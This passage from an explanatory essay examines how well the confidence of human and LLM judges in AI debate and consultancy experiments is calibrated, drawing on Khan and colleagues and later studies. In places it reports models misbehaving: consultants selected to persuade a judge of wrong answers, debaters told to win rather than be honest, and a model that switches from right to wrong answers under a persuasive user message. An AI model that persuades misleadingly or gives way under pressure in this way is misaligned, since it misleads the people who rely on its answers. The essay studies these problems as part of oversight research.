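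Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be close to 50% whenever swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict. In runs from early 2024, average confidence was lower in those cases, but they also noted "25% of the total cases" in which the verdict flipped but the model stayed over 98% confident. They give no count and don't make clear which total they mean. If it is all the debates judged, at least one verdict in eight was wrong at over 98% confidence, since one verdict in each flipped pair must be wrong. If it is only the flipped cases, the share of such errors was smaller and depends on how often verdicts flipped. Either way, some of the model's near-certainty came from the order of the answers.

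They also considered GPT-4-Base, the version of the model before the training that turns it into an assistant. They expected its probabilities to be better calibrated, but its position bias was so strong that it always chose A, so they could not use it.

### Stated numbers

A single call is enough to get a stated confidence from any model that writes text. The wording of the request matters. Radharapu and colleagues asked for a score for "how confident you are about your answer" and for "how likely your answer is to be correct", and tested scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100. Only the second wording is a request for a probability, which a calibration curve requires.

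Researchers disagree about what a judge's stated confidence measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two accounts. The number may be a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it may come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A readout would inherit the errors in the token probabilities, which a separate evaluation could correct.

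Comparisons of token probabilities with stated confidence have given mixed results. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both on 490 pairs of answers. Where the token probabilities for answer A averaged 98%, A was better in 61% of pairs. Where the judge's stated probabilities for A averaged 88%, A was better in 76%. Across five bins, weighted equally regardless of size, the average gap between the probability given to A and how often A was better was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. But *Trust or Escalate* (2025) found almost the same ECE for both, 0.217 and 0.215, when it measured GPT-4-Turbo's agreement with the majority of human annotators on a set of chatbot answers. The stated probabilities were worse at ranking verdicts in that test, with an AUROC of 0.550 against 0.642.

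Stated numbers rank answers poorly partly because they cluster near the top of the scale. Dai and Wang's models, for example, used three values for most of their ratings. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drew ten responses per question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as correct ones. These problems were open-ended, so a well-calibrated confidence can easily be below 0.5, unlike in a choice between A and B.

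The crowding persisted when Wang and colleagues trained one of the models with a reward for calibration. Such training can adjust only the confidence values the model produces, and it adjusts each value in proportion to how often the model already produces it, so a value the model almost never produces tends to stay rare. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

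### False certainty in words and in numbers

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared a numeric scale with other ways of expressing uncertainty. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, 450 short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box and is not in the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The evidence left the answer open in 300 puzzles and settled it in 150. The model responded in three formats:

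- It completed a sentence, using a word such as "is" or "might".
- It answered the question or wrote "I don't know".
- It gave a confidence score from 1 to 5, where only 5 counted as certain.

On the open puzzles, the model expressed false certainty in 14% of cases when using words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when using numbers. The numeric criterion was lenient, since even a score of 4 would have counted as uncertain. But the prompt may have raised the 80% figure, because it made the model give a score without first answering the question, whereas a judge usually rates a verdict it has already given.

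Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked inside the model for the cause and found features, or recurring patterns of activity, that make words such as "might" more likely. The model appears to express certainty by default, and a small group of these features overrides that default when the evidence is incomplete. Amplifying the 20 most influential features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentence format and 30 of 82 in the abstention format, but only 1 of 241 in the numeric format. In those numeric errors, the model already gave the score 5 an average probability of 95%, and amplifying the features barely changed it.

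This suggests that a model can have internal information about its uncertainty that its stated number doesn't reflect. The evidence comes from one small model with its reasoning mode off, and Mazzaccara and colleagues cite other work in which larger models and written reasoning reduce overconfidence.

### Repeated samples, panels and simulated annotators

Repeated sampling uses consistency as a measure of confidence. The experimenter runs the judge several times with some randomness and takes the share of runs that agree. Kenton and colleagues used eight runs. This works even when the judge reasons first, because each run produces new reasoning. The results are coarse because eight votes can give only 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% or 100%. A judge that picks A in 90% of runs will pick it all eight times in 43% of such sets, and its confidence will then be recorded as 100%. The extra computation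 may also bring little benefit. *Trust or Escalate* tried more elaborate methods, such as sampling several chains of reasoning and measuring how much their meanings vary, and found that they mostly performed about as well as a token probability or a stated number.

The votes in a panel come from judges that differ in model, prompt or answer order. The vote margin is the winner's lead as a share of all votes, so a 13 to 3 result gives a margin of 0.625. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash predict which of two versions of a web page had done better in a real trial with visitors. Each prediction used 16 to 20 votes, split evenly between the two image orders.

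Sixteen of these votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. By the usual formula, n votes with an average correlation of r are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.47. With that correlation, a thousand votes would be worth only about 2.1 independent ones. Dooskin also found that unanimous verdicts were repeatable but not reliably correct. Of the 33 unanimous verdicts, 31 also appeared in an earlier run, and all 31 came out the same way. Only 25 of the 33 were correct, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been correct 31 times.

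Votes from different models are not necessarily independent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, Dooskin's judges with different models or prompts scored 0.74 to 0.88 for agreement with one another, but only about 0.2 for agreement with the real outcomes. In Xu's panel of three judges, 14 of 27 wrong verdicts on conflicting evidence were unanimous. When about the same share of verdicts was kept, 25.0% of those selected by vote margin were wrong, compared with 20.7% of those selected by the judges' mean confidence.

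*Trust or Escalate* simulates annotators to get varied votes from a single model. For each of five human annotators, the model sees five comparisons with that person's preferences, then judges a new pair. The average of the five token probabilities is the confidence, which the paper then uses in a procedure that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. On the chatbot answers, simulating annotators reduced GPT-4-Turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Examples with random labels had already reduced ECE to 0.113, so most of the calibration gain seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, and only a small part from the real preferences. Because the method aims to predict what most annotators prefer, it could give high confidence to a popular wrong answer.

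### How people give their confidence

The human judges in the trials of Khan and colleagues divided 100% between A and B in steps of five points. They could not enter 50% or give either answer more than 95%, so their confidence in the chosen answer was always between 55% and 95%. During training they saw a quadratic score designed to reward calibrated probabilities, but many concluded that the best strategy was to give the maximum every time. The team removed the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration and had them practise on an online calibration game for one to two hours.

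Participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* rated their feeling of confidence from 0 to 100 instead of giving a probability.

Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge requested. Judges could see on screen the score they would get if each answer proved correct, and a leaderboard ranked them by average score, although their hourly pay did not depend on it. Raising a probability from 95% to 99% adds 0.06 to the score if the verdict is right and subtracts 2.32 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only if the judge is right more than 97.5% of the time. A model that simply writes a number in response to a prompt faces no such penalty.

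### Why capped and uncapped scales are not directly comparable

A model's token probability can come arbitrarily close to 100%, but people using Khan and colleagues' scale can enter at most 95%. Suppose a person and a model both have 99% confidence in a set of verdicts, and both are right 97% of the time. Both are overconfident by two points. The model's recorded confidence shows this, but the person has to enter 95% and so appears underconfident by two points. If both were right 85% of the time, the model would appear overconfident by 14 points and the person by 10. The scale also has no 50% option, so a person who has no idea must enter at least 55% and appears overconfident by five points.

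An analyst can reduce the mismatch by lowering every model confidence above 95% to 95% and rounding the rest to the values available to people. The invented judge M, which was right in 80% of the verdicts it gave at 98%, would still be overconfident by 15 points instead of 18, so the missing cap would explain only 3 points of its error. Comparing selective accuracy at equal coverage also helps, because it uses only the order of the confidences. But the cap can leave many human verdicts tied at 95%, and their order is then unknown.

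These adjustments put the numbers on the same range, but a softmax still measures a preference between two tokens, while a person reports how confident they are in their verdict. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* makes a closer comparison by asking both its human and model judges for a number from 0 to 100. However, this comparison relies on stated numbers, and those from models tend to cluster at a few high values.

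## What did the first direct comparison of human and model judges find?

In the winter of 2023–24, Khan and colleagues had 21 people and GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debates and consultancies, then drew calibration and selective-accuracy curves for both. The people were underconfident after debates. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under every protocol, and in consultancy even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate. Later experimenters, including Kenton and colleagues in 2024, copied much of the set-up.

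### Stories, arguments and judges

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The team used science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which the judges were unlikely to have read. A typical story was about 7,000 tokens long (about 5,000 words). Each question originally had four answers, and the team kept the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting. The main test had 47 questions, each about a different story.

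GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters and the consultant. In each of three rounds, each debater could write up to 150 words and the consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument under either protocol. To make the arguments persuasive, the debater or consultant wrote 16 versions of each one (best-of-16 sampling). Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge couldn't see the story, read each version and gave a probability that the answer it argued for was right. The version with the highest probability went into the transcript.

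Each human judge worked through the 47 questions over four weeks, and the team varied which protocol each judge got for each question. Every question appeared under every protocol, so differences in accuracy between protocols can't be due to one having harder questions. Each judge read a freshly generated transcript, wrote an explanation of the verdict and never learned whether the verdict was right. The team collected 953 verdicts, about 20 per question, or five under each protocol.

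### Accuracy

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Judges who saw only the question and the two answers did little better than chance. (The human figure of 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.) Debate raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 28 points, which closed more than half of the gap to its accuracy when it read the whole story. Consultancy raised its accuracy by 6 points.

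The consultancy figures average accuracy when the consultant defended the right answer with accuracy when it defended the wrong one. An accuracy of 54% therefore means that GPT-4-Turbo accepted consultants defending the right answer only 8 percentage points more often than those defending the wrong one. For people, the difference was 56 points. If both had accepted 90% of the consultants defending the right answer, for example, GPT-4-Turbo would have accepted 82% of those defending the wrong one, and people 34%.

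People gave 161 wrong verdicts, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The team went through all of them, reading the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In another 14%, the judge went along with the consultant although there was no plausible evidence. Debates mostly failed for a different reason: in 67% of the failures, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Careless reading by the judge played a part in 25% of the failed debates and 11% of the failed consultancies. (One error could have several causes.)

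These causes suggest that more skilful experts would help the judge in a debate and harm it in a consultancy. Khan and colleagues found this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Its accuracy rose as they made the debaters more persuasive and fell as they made the consultants more persuasive.

### Human confidence

In static debate, dropping every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. Accuracy was higher for debate than for consultancy at every threshold.

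The same figures also show underconfidence. All the verdicts together were 88% accurate and the 65% that were kept were 94% accurate, so the excluded verdicts were therefore about 77% accurate. Yet the judges' confidence in each excluded verdict was only between 55% and 70%. With only about 80 of these verdicts, their true accuracy could be as low as 67%, but the result agrees with the calibration curve, which shows people underconfident in both forms of debate.

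In two of the published transcripts, human judges chose the wrong answer with low confidence. One debate was about why a character named Paul is in Tangier. Paul is looking for a source of protein, while the narrator is scouting for places to send thrill-seeking tourists. The debater for the right answer quoted Paul's line about protein three times but never proved who had said it. The judge couldn't tell which man had which job and chose the answer about tourists with 55% confidence, the lowest the scale allows. The judge in the Haron Gorka consultancy, who never saw the line about Canopus, also chose the wrong answer at 55%. The team picked these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often judges were unsure when they were wrong.

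A human judge could also reject a wrong consultant's claim with some confidence. One consultant claimed that a senator had "chewed out" a man named Conners. The judge asked twice for a passage showing this, and the consultant finally conceded that the text describes no direct confrontation. The judge rejected the claim with 85% confidence.

Khan and colleagues also cite lower Brier scores as evidence that people were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. The higher accuracy of the debate verdicts weakens this evidence. The Brier score's uncertainty term is 0.106 for debate and 0.172 for consultancy, so debate would have scored 0.066 better even with identical calibration and resolution. Michael and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In their earlier experiments, people's ECE, which has no uncertainty term, was also lower after debate than after consultancy, whether the experts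 were human or AI.

The human judges also varied less in debate than in consultancy, in both accuracy and Brier score. Nearly all the extra variation in consultancy came from sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. When the consultant argued for the right answer, the results looked much like those for debate.

### GPT-4-Turbo's confidence

To plot the model's calibration curves, Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that people had read and took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B. The points on its curves fell below the diagonal under all four protocols.

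The selective-accuracy curves show that debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy at every level of coverage, as it had for people. The more serious problem is that accuracy in consultancy stayed low even when only the most confident verdicts were kept. Lowering the model's confidence wouldn't have solved this, because the same unreliable verdicts would still have ranked as the most confident, and many errors would have passed any threshold.

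### Why a one-sided argument inflates confidence

A convincing case is evidence for an answer only if it is more likely to appear when the answer is right. Suppose a consultant makes a convincing case 95% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 85% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. After reading a convincing case, a judge should put the chance that the consultant is right at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or 53%. A judge who looks only at how well the quotations support the answer might report 95%. In a debate on the same question, the judge would usually see a convincing case for each answer, and the conflict would be a reason for doubt.

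People make this mistake even when they know they are hearing one side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of six legal cases and asked them to estimate how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments. Some students also read both, while others read only one side's arguments or none. The instructions said repeatedly that the jurors had seen more, and the arguments added no facts to the background summary that everyone received.

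Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments estimated 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and students who read only the defendant's estimated 9.5. Each student also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for students who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both. Students who had read one side were thus slightly more confident, but their estimates were no more accurate, and those who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to coherence, because one-sided arguments form a consistent story and people take consistency as a sign that they are right.

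A further experiment suggests that debate might help by presenting the opposing case to the judge. Before estimating the vote, half of the students had to say whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. Answering this question cut the gap between the estimates of students who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students who were asked rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so the others had probably failed to think about the opposing case rather than dismissed it.

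Like the students, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study adjusted too little for missing evidence. Their accuracy was ten points lower in consultancy than in debate, but their confidence was only slightly lower. The students, by contrast, were more confident when given only one side.

The team also warned GPT-4-Turbo in its prompt that the consultant might be defending the wrong answer, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain its overconfidence. Best-of-16 sampling probably explains part of it. Each of the consultant's arguments was chosen from 16 candidates because it led GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, to give the consultant's answer the highest probability. The team then measured confidence by giving the same model the same kind of prompt and recording the same kind of probability. The result was therefore close to the highest of 16 readings, which tends to be too high. If the readings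 followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on average.

The selection was equally strong for consultants arguing for right and wrong answers. It pushed the judge's confidence in both towards 100%, so confidence could do little to distinguish them. In a debate, both sides' arguments were selected in the same way, so the effects opposed each other. The human judges may have resisted more easily because these arguments were chosen to persuade GPT-4-Turbo, not people. The experiment doesn't show how much of the model's overconfidence would remain with unselected arguments. Still, selected arguments are a fair test for anyone who plans to train a model on a judge's verdicts, since training also favours whatever persuades that judge.

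### Pooling human verdicts

Khan and colleagues also tested whether combining several people's verdicts was more accurate than relying on one person's. They had four to eight verdicts per question under each protocol and combined them in four ways: taking the most confident verdict, taking a simple majority, adding up the confidence given to each answer, and adding up the squares of those confidences. All four methods raised accuracy under every protocol. The two that weight votes by confidence did best, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

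With 47 questions, the difference between 95% and 98% is only one or two questions. The gain over a single judge is larger, and its size is plausible. Five judges who were each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would reach 98.6% by majority vote. People's errors on the same question are rarely entirely unrelated, because some questions are hard for everyone. But each judge here had read a different transcript, so a debater who chose poor quotations in one debate might have chosen better ones in another. The team leaves open whether pooling mainly corrected judges' mistakes or debaters' mistakes.

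Pooling verdicts helped GPT-4-Turbo less. On a larger set of 400 questions, taking the majority of several verdicts on the same debate raised accuracy by about four points over a single verdict, and three votes were enough for the full gain. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. The pooled votes all came from the same model reading the same transcript, and a majority can't correct an error that most of the votes share.

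### How well the comparison holds up

The 95% cap on people's confidence may have hidden some overconfidence at the top of their scale. Michael and colleagues, who let people report up to 99% confidence, found overconfidence between 90% and 100% in every condition. The cap doesn't explain the underconfidence at the lower end, where people gave 70% or less to verdicts that were about 77% accurate, though they could have entered more. Nor does it explain the model's poor selective accuracy in consultancy, because a cap on confidence doesn't change whether a verdict is correct.

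The judges also did different tasks. People had to explain each verdict before submitting it. GPT-4-Turbo reasoned in writing for the verdicts that produced the 76% and 54% accuracy figures, but not when the team measured its confidence. Combining those figures with the calibration curve therefore wouldn't show how overconfident the reasoning judge was.

With only 47 questions, each counted once, the 95% interval for the model's 76% accuracy in debate runs from about 62% to 86%, which nearly reaches the human 88%. The ranking of the protocols has more support. Debate also beat consultancy for every model judge on the 400 questions. The team had run seven smaller experiments with human judges while refining the set-up, using different prompts, debaters and word limits. Across these and the main test, human accuracy in static debate ranged from 86% to 92%, and debate beat consultancy wherever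 both were tried. Combining all 3,315 human verdicts gave curves similar to those from the 953. The model's calibration curve has not been confirmed on other sets of questions in this way.

The human judges also had the advantage of selection and training. The team chose them for their agreement with one another, a method that didn't require the right answers but ranked people almost exactly as their accuracy did. The judges had played the calibration game and practised on 24 easier questions with the answers revealed. GPT-4-Turbo had no comparable preparation for the main test. When the team showed it a few solved debates first, its accuracy rose by as much as six points, half of the 12-point gap between people and the model in debate.

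These objections do least to weaken the advantage of debate over consultancy. Kenton and colleagues later found the same advantage on nine tasks, with weaker and stronger model judges, though their result is about accuracy, not calibration. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that human judges' Brier scores improved after a debate and got worse after a consultancy. But consultancy is a weak baseline, and debate's advantage over having no arguments seems to depend on hiding the story from the judge. When Khan and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, using one model for every role, debate did worse than the model answering alone on nine of ten benchmarks.

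The finding that people's confidence is useful for filtering debate verdicts also holds, at least for trained judges, because it depends on the order of their confidences and not on the scale. The contrast between underconfident people and an overconfident model is less secure. It is based on one model, since superseded, whose confidence came from a single token and whose opponents had selected their arguments using that same measure. Later experiments, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which did not use hidden text, address whether the contrast extends to newer judges.

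## Does interaction with the judge change calibration?

In trials by Khan and colleagues, sending messages to the debaters did not change human judges' accuracy and made no significant difference to their confidence or Brier scores. GPT-4-Turbo, which read the same transcripts afterwards, was better calibrated on debates that contained a human judge's messages than on debates that contained none. Khan and colleagues think this is probably because the model could read what the judge had written. If the model was relying on the judge's opinion, the improvement would disappear when no person took part.

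### What the four conditions compare

In an interactive debate, the human judge could write a message after the first round and another after the second. Both debaters read each message before their next speech. Static debates had no such messages, but static consultancies already contained GPT-4-Turbo's questions.

The experiment compares human messages with no messages in debate, but human questions with a model's questions in consultancy. The trials included no consultancy without questions, so they can't show whether questioning a consultant improves calibration.

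The debaters' instructions also differed. Khan and colleagues told the interactive debaters, but not the static ones, that their main objective was to win, "not absolute honesty". They told consultants the same thing in both versions. This instruction may have made the interactive debaters more evasive, which would have hidden some of the benefit of asking them questions.

### Accuracy and calibration with and without messages

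The team was surprised that human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, because a judge who can send messages can ask the debaters to address whatever is still unclear. There were only about 240 verdicts under each protocol, which may be too few to detect a real difference of five percentage points.

The causes of human judges' errors may explain why messages helped so little. In the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer often chose poor quotations, but left the judge's questions unaddressed in only 5% of them, or roughly 10% of those that were interactive. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better evidence but can't say which passage to look for.

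On the larger set of 400 questions, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, and several models then judged the transcripts. All were less accurate than on static debates. The team had instructed GPT-4-Turbo only to ask questions, and suggested that it probe suspicious claims, flawed reasoning and unverified quotations. The debaters' speeches had a word limit, so answering may have used up words they needed for rebuttals, but the team did not test this. The team reported no calibration curves for these debates.

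On the transcripts of the human trials, GPT-4-Turbo's calibration curve was closer to the diagonal for interactive debate than for static debate, but its curves for the two kinds of consultancy were similar.

### Did the model borrow the person's opinion?

A message such as "I'm leaning towards A" reveals one judge's opinion to the next. This example comes from the earlier debates of Michael and colleagues, where human judges often wrote such things in their final message. Khan and colleagues therefore deleted that message when they used the debates to train GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge. Khan and colleagues do not report how often human judges wrote such messages in their own trials.

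A model could become better calibrated by adopting a more accurate person's verdicts, without getting any better at assessing evidence. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on average and is right in 76% of debates, so it is overconfident by 19 points. If it always adopted the verdict of a person who is right 88% of the time and still reported 95% confidence, its overconfidence would fall to 7 points.

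The explanation is plausible because model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* often switched to the majority view of their panel. But people had to write their messages before the last round, when their opinions may still have been tentative. None of the sixteen human judges who filled in a questionnaire during the pilot experiments said they usually decided after the first round.

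Another possible explanation is that the person's questions drew out better evidence, although people's own accuracy did not rise, which counts against this. Questions might also make a model more cautious regardless of their content. Chance could account for some of the difference too, because the team generated a new debate for each judge, so the static and interactive curves come from different transcripts.

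### Why did the same thing not happen in consultancy?

Copying people's verdicts would have raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 24 points in consultancy and 12 in debate, so a person's opinion should have been more useful to the model in consultancy. Yet its calibration was about the same whether a person or a model had asked the questions. Khan and colleagues don't explain this, so the possible reasons that follow are inferences.

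Human judges may reveal less of their opinion when they question one consultant than when they question two debaters. With two debaters, a judge can naturally say who is ahead and ask the one behind to respond. With one consultant, the obvious message is a request for evidence, like the repeated request for a passage in which the senator "chewed out" Conners, which shows doubt without stating a verdict. The consultant also replies, and best-of-16 sampling selects the reply that GPT-4-Turbo rates most convincing.

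Another possibility is that static consultancy already had whatever benefit questions bring. In a separate experiment with up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in consultancy rose with the number of rounds. Consultants became less persuasive whether defending the right answer or the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that further questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. If a model's questions reduce overconfidence as much as a person's do, the two consultancy curves should look alike.

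The wording of the judge's prompt may also have contributed. In consultancy, Khan and colleagues asked the model to decide based on "your previous rounds of questioning", which presented the person's questions as the model's own. Their debate prompt had no such phrase. A model might treat an opinion differently if the prompt attributes it to the model, but nobody has tested this on these transcripts.

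### A test that would separate the causes

Khan and colleagues released the data from their human trials, so other researchers could study this without recruiting new judges. They could give a model several versions of the same interactive debate, changing the messages but not the debaters' speeches, and record its confidence in each version. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the messages | The model follows the person's opinion | The questions drew out better evidence | Any questioning makes the model cautious |
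|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them | Overconfidence returns | Calibration stays better | Overconfidence returns |
| Replace them with neutral questions | Overconfidence returns | Calibration stays better | Calibration stays better |
| Use messages from a judge who was wrong | Confidence shifts towards the wrong answer | Little change | Confidence falls, whichever answer the model favours |
| Use messages written by a model | Confidence shifts towards the answer that model favours | Little change | Calibration stays better |

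Removing the judge's messages can leave traces of them, because a debater may repeat the judge's point when answering it. An editor would have to remove those traces too, or delete only the sentences that express an opinion. Deleting only the opinions would leave the questions in place, so if overconfidence then returned, the opinions would be the likely cause.

People chose the wrong answer in about 12% of debates, so only around 29 interactive debates had a human judge who was wrong. These debates probably had weaker arguments for the right answer, so a model might fail on them even without seeing the judge's messages. Researchers should therefore test the model on each debate with and without the messages. They could also reverse the opinion in a message, changing "leaning towards A" to "leaning towards B". If that edit alone moved the model's confidence from A to B, it would be strong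 evidence that the model follows the person's opinion.

In a second comparison, the debaters could debate the same question again and answer questions written by a model. If calibration improved as much as it did when a person asked the questions, human opinion would not be needed to explain the original result. If it didn't improve, the model might have asked worse questions, so this comparison is informative mainly when calibration improves.

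Accuracy and average confidence should be reported separately for every version, because a judge can narrow the gap between them either by copying a good opinion or by becoming more cautious. Counting verdict changes would not be enough, because a change in the transcript could leave nearly all verdicts the same and still lower confidence, for example from 98% to 80%. Elasky and colleagues tested judges on the same questions with and without the speeches that followed the critic's opening, and found that three judges gave the same verdict both times on 94% to 99% of the questions.

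### Does confidence rise with the evidence?

A judge's confidence should change as a debate proceeds. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how confidence changes in models that answer questions as clues accumulate. It tests whether their confidence is calibrated at every turn and rises as useful information arrives.

Some of the tests were built with a method called Hinter–Guesser. One model, the hinter, receives the name of a secret object or city and outputs one clue per turn. For the Indonesian city of Bogor, the clues include that it is in Asia, inland and tropical. Another model, the guesser, outputs its best guess and whether other answers are still possible. The dialogue ends when the guess is right and the guesser marks it as the only answer that fits. The second condition is needed because a guess can be right by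 luck long before the clues identify the answer.

The researchers then kept these dialogues fixed and had four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families guess again at each turn. Like the judge of a static transcript, the models could not choose what to ask, but they were producing an answer rather than assessing someone else's.

Because some dialogues are longer than others, the researchers express each turn as a fraction of the dialogue, so turn 3 of 6 and turn 5 of 10 both count as 0.5. They group turns by this fraction and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups:

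InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|,

where B is the number of groups. Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence, but this measure groups them by progress through the dialogue. It can therefore miss errors that cancel. If a model gives half of its answers at the midpoint 90% confidence and the other half 10%, and is right in 50% of each, its InfoECE there is zero.

They use Kendall's τ to check whether confidence rises during a dialogue. Across every pair of turns, τ is the number of pairs in which the later turn has higher confidence, minus the number in which it has lower confidence, divided by the total number of pairs. For confidences of 50%, 70%, 60% and 90%, five pairs rise and one falls, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

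On the city game, Llama 3.1 70B guessed correctly on 18.6% of turns, and its stated confidence had an InfoECE of 65.5 percentage points and a τ of 0.17. When the researchers instead asked whether the clues made the guess the only possible answer, and took the probability the model gave to "yes" as its confidence, InfoECE fell to 5.3 points and τ rose to 0.82. This question suits the game unusually well, because the dialogues end when the guesser considers the answer unique. The method did less well elsewhere, with an InfoECE of 45.9 points for the largest Qwen model on the object game.

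### More messages without more information

Confidence might also rise just because a conversation gets longer. To test this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced a real clue with an exchange that added no information, in which one side asks whether this is a valid hint and the other answers yes. They asked each model whether its guess was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. In the city game, the smaller Llama model's confidence rose from 73.6% to 85.4% after the empty exchange, compared with 83.3% after a real clue.

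The sufficiency question gave better results for the larger Llama model. Its confidence fell from 14.3% to 3.0% after an empty exchange and rose to 27.6% after a real clue. Even this method was not reliable for every model, since the largest Qwen model's confidence fell by 13 points after a real clue. Across all models, methods and games, real clues produced a statistically significant change in 27 of 40 comparisons, and empty exchanges did so in 18.

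The researchers also compared the dialogue with a short summary of the same clues. Accuracy differed by less than one point on average, but confidence often changed considerably. On the city game, the larger Llama model's stated confidence rose from 80.6% after the dialogue to 87.7% after the summary, while the smaller model's fell from 87.3% to 72.8%. Changing the form of the same information can thus change calibration with little change in accuracy. Comparisons of static and interactive judging should allow for this, because adding messages changes a transcript's form as well as its content.

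Khan and colleagues provide a little evidence on how an actual judge's confidence changes between rounds. When GPT-4-Turbo rated possible speeches, it gave the wrong answer a lower probability in later rounds and the right answer a higher one. Yet extra rounds did not raise its final accuracy in debate. The ratings may not reflect its confidence in a full debate, because the model saw each speech next to a stock reply rather than the opponent's real one.

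### When a message pushes for a different answer

The messages in the tests so far were helpful or empty, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used persuasive ones in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B a factual question, then replied to its answer with a persuasive message urging it to reconsider. They calculated confidence from the average log probability of the answer's tokens and computed ECE separately for each turn.

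After the message, the model became more overconfident, and its ECE rose by 19.98, 14.24 and 10.30 percentage points on three sets of questions. It switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than from wrong to right. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so a user who took higher confidence as a sign of correction would often have been misled.

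Averaging over all turns can hide changes in calibration between turns. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model's ECE was 6.4 points at the first turn and 26.4 at the second, but only 9.4 when the researchers pooled all turns. They found the same problem when they corrected the model's confidence with a small network trained on its internal activity. Training the network for calibration over the pooled turns left an ECE of 21.3 points at the second turn, while training it for calibration at each turn reduced this to 2.3.

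One of their comparisons resembles the proposed test of removing a judge's messages. They recalculated confidence in the later answers, giving the model only the original question and the answer. On what appear to be the same TriviaQA questions, ECE at the second turn was 8.1 points without the conversation and 26.4 with it. This suggests that much of the added overconfidence came from including the persuasive message in the input.

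The user in this experiment addressed the model directly and wanted it to change its answer, whereas the person in an interactive debate was writing to the debaters. The models were also small, and the effect varied between them. Averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, ECE rose by 10.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Still, if an unsupported message can raise confidence in a wrong answer, a mistaken message from a human judge might do so too.

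Being able to ask questions doesn't guarantee good calibration for human judges either. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges' average Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, and they were markedly overconfident at the upper end of the scale. After debate, the score improved from 0.272 to 0.231.

### Debaters who grow surer of winning

Debaters can become overconfident too. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) studied 60 debates among ten models on policy questions. Each debater privately estimated its chance of winning after each of three speeches. These estimates measure a debater's confidence that it will win, not a judge's confidence in a verdict, so they can't show whether judges become more overconfident as a debate goes on.

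The design makes it possible to detect overconfidence without knowing who won. Only one side can win, so the two debaters' chances must add up to 100% and average 50%. The models instead put their own chances of winning at an average of 72.9% at the start and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%.

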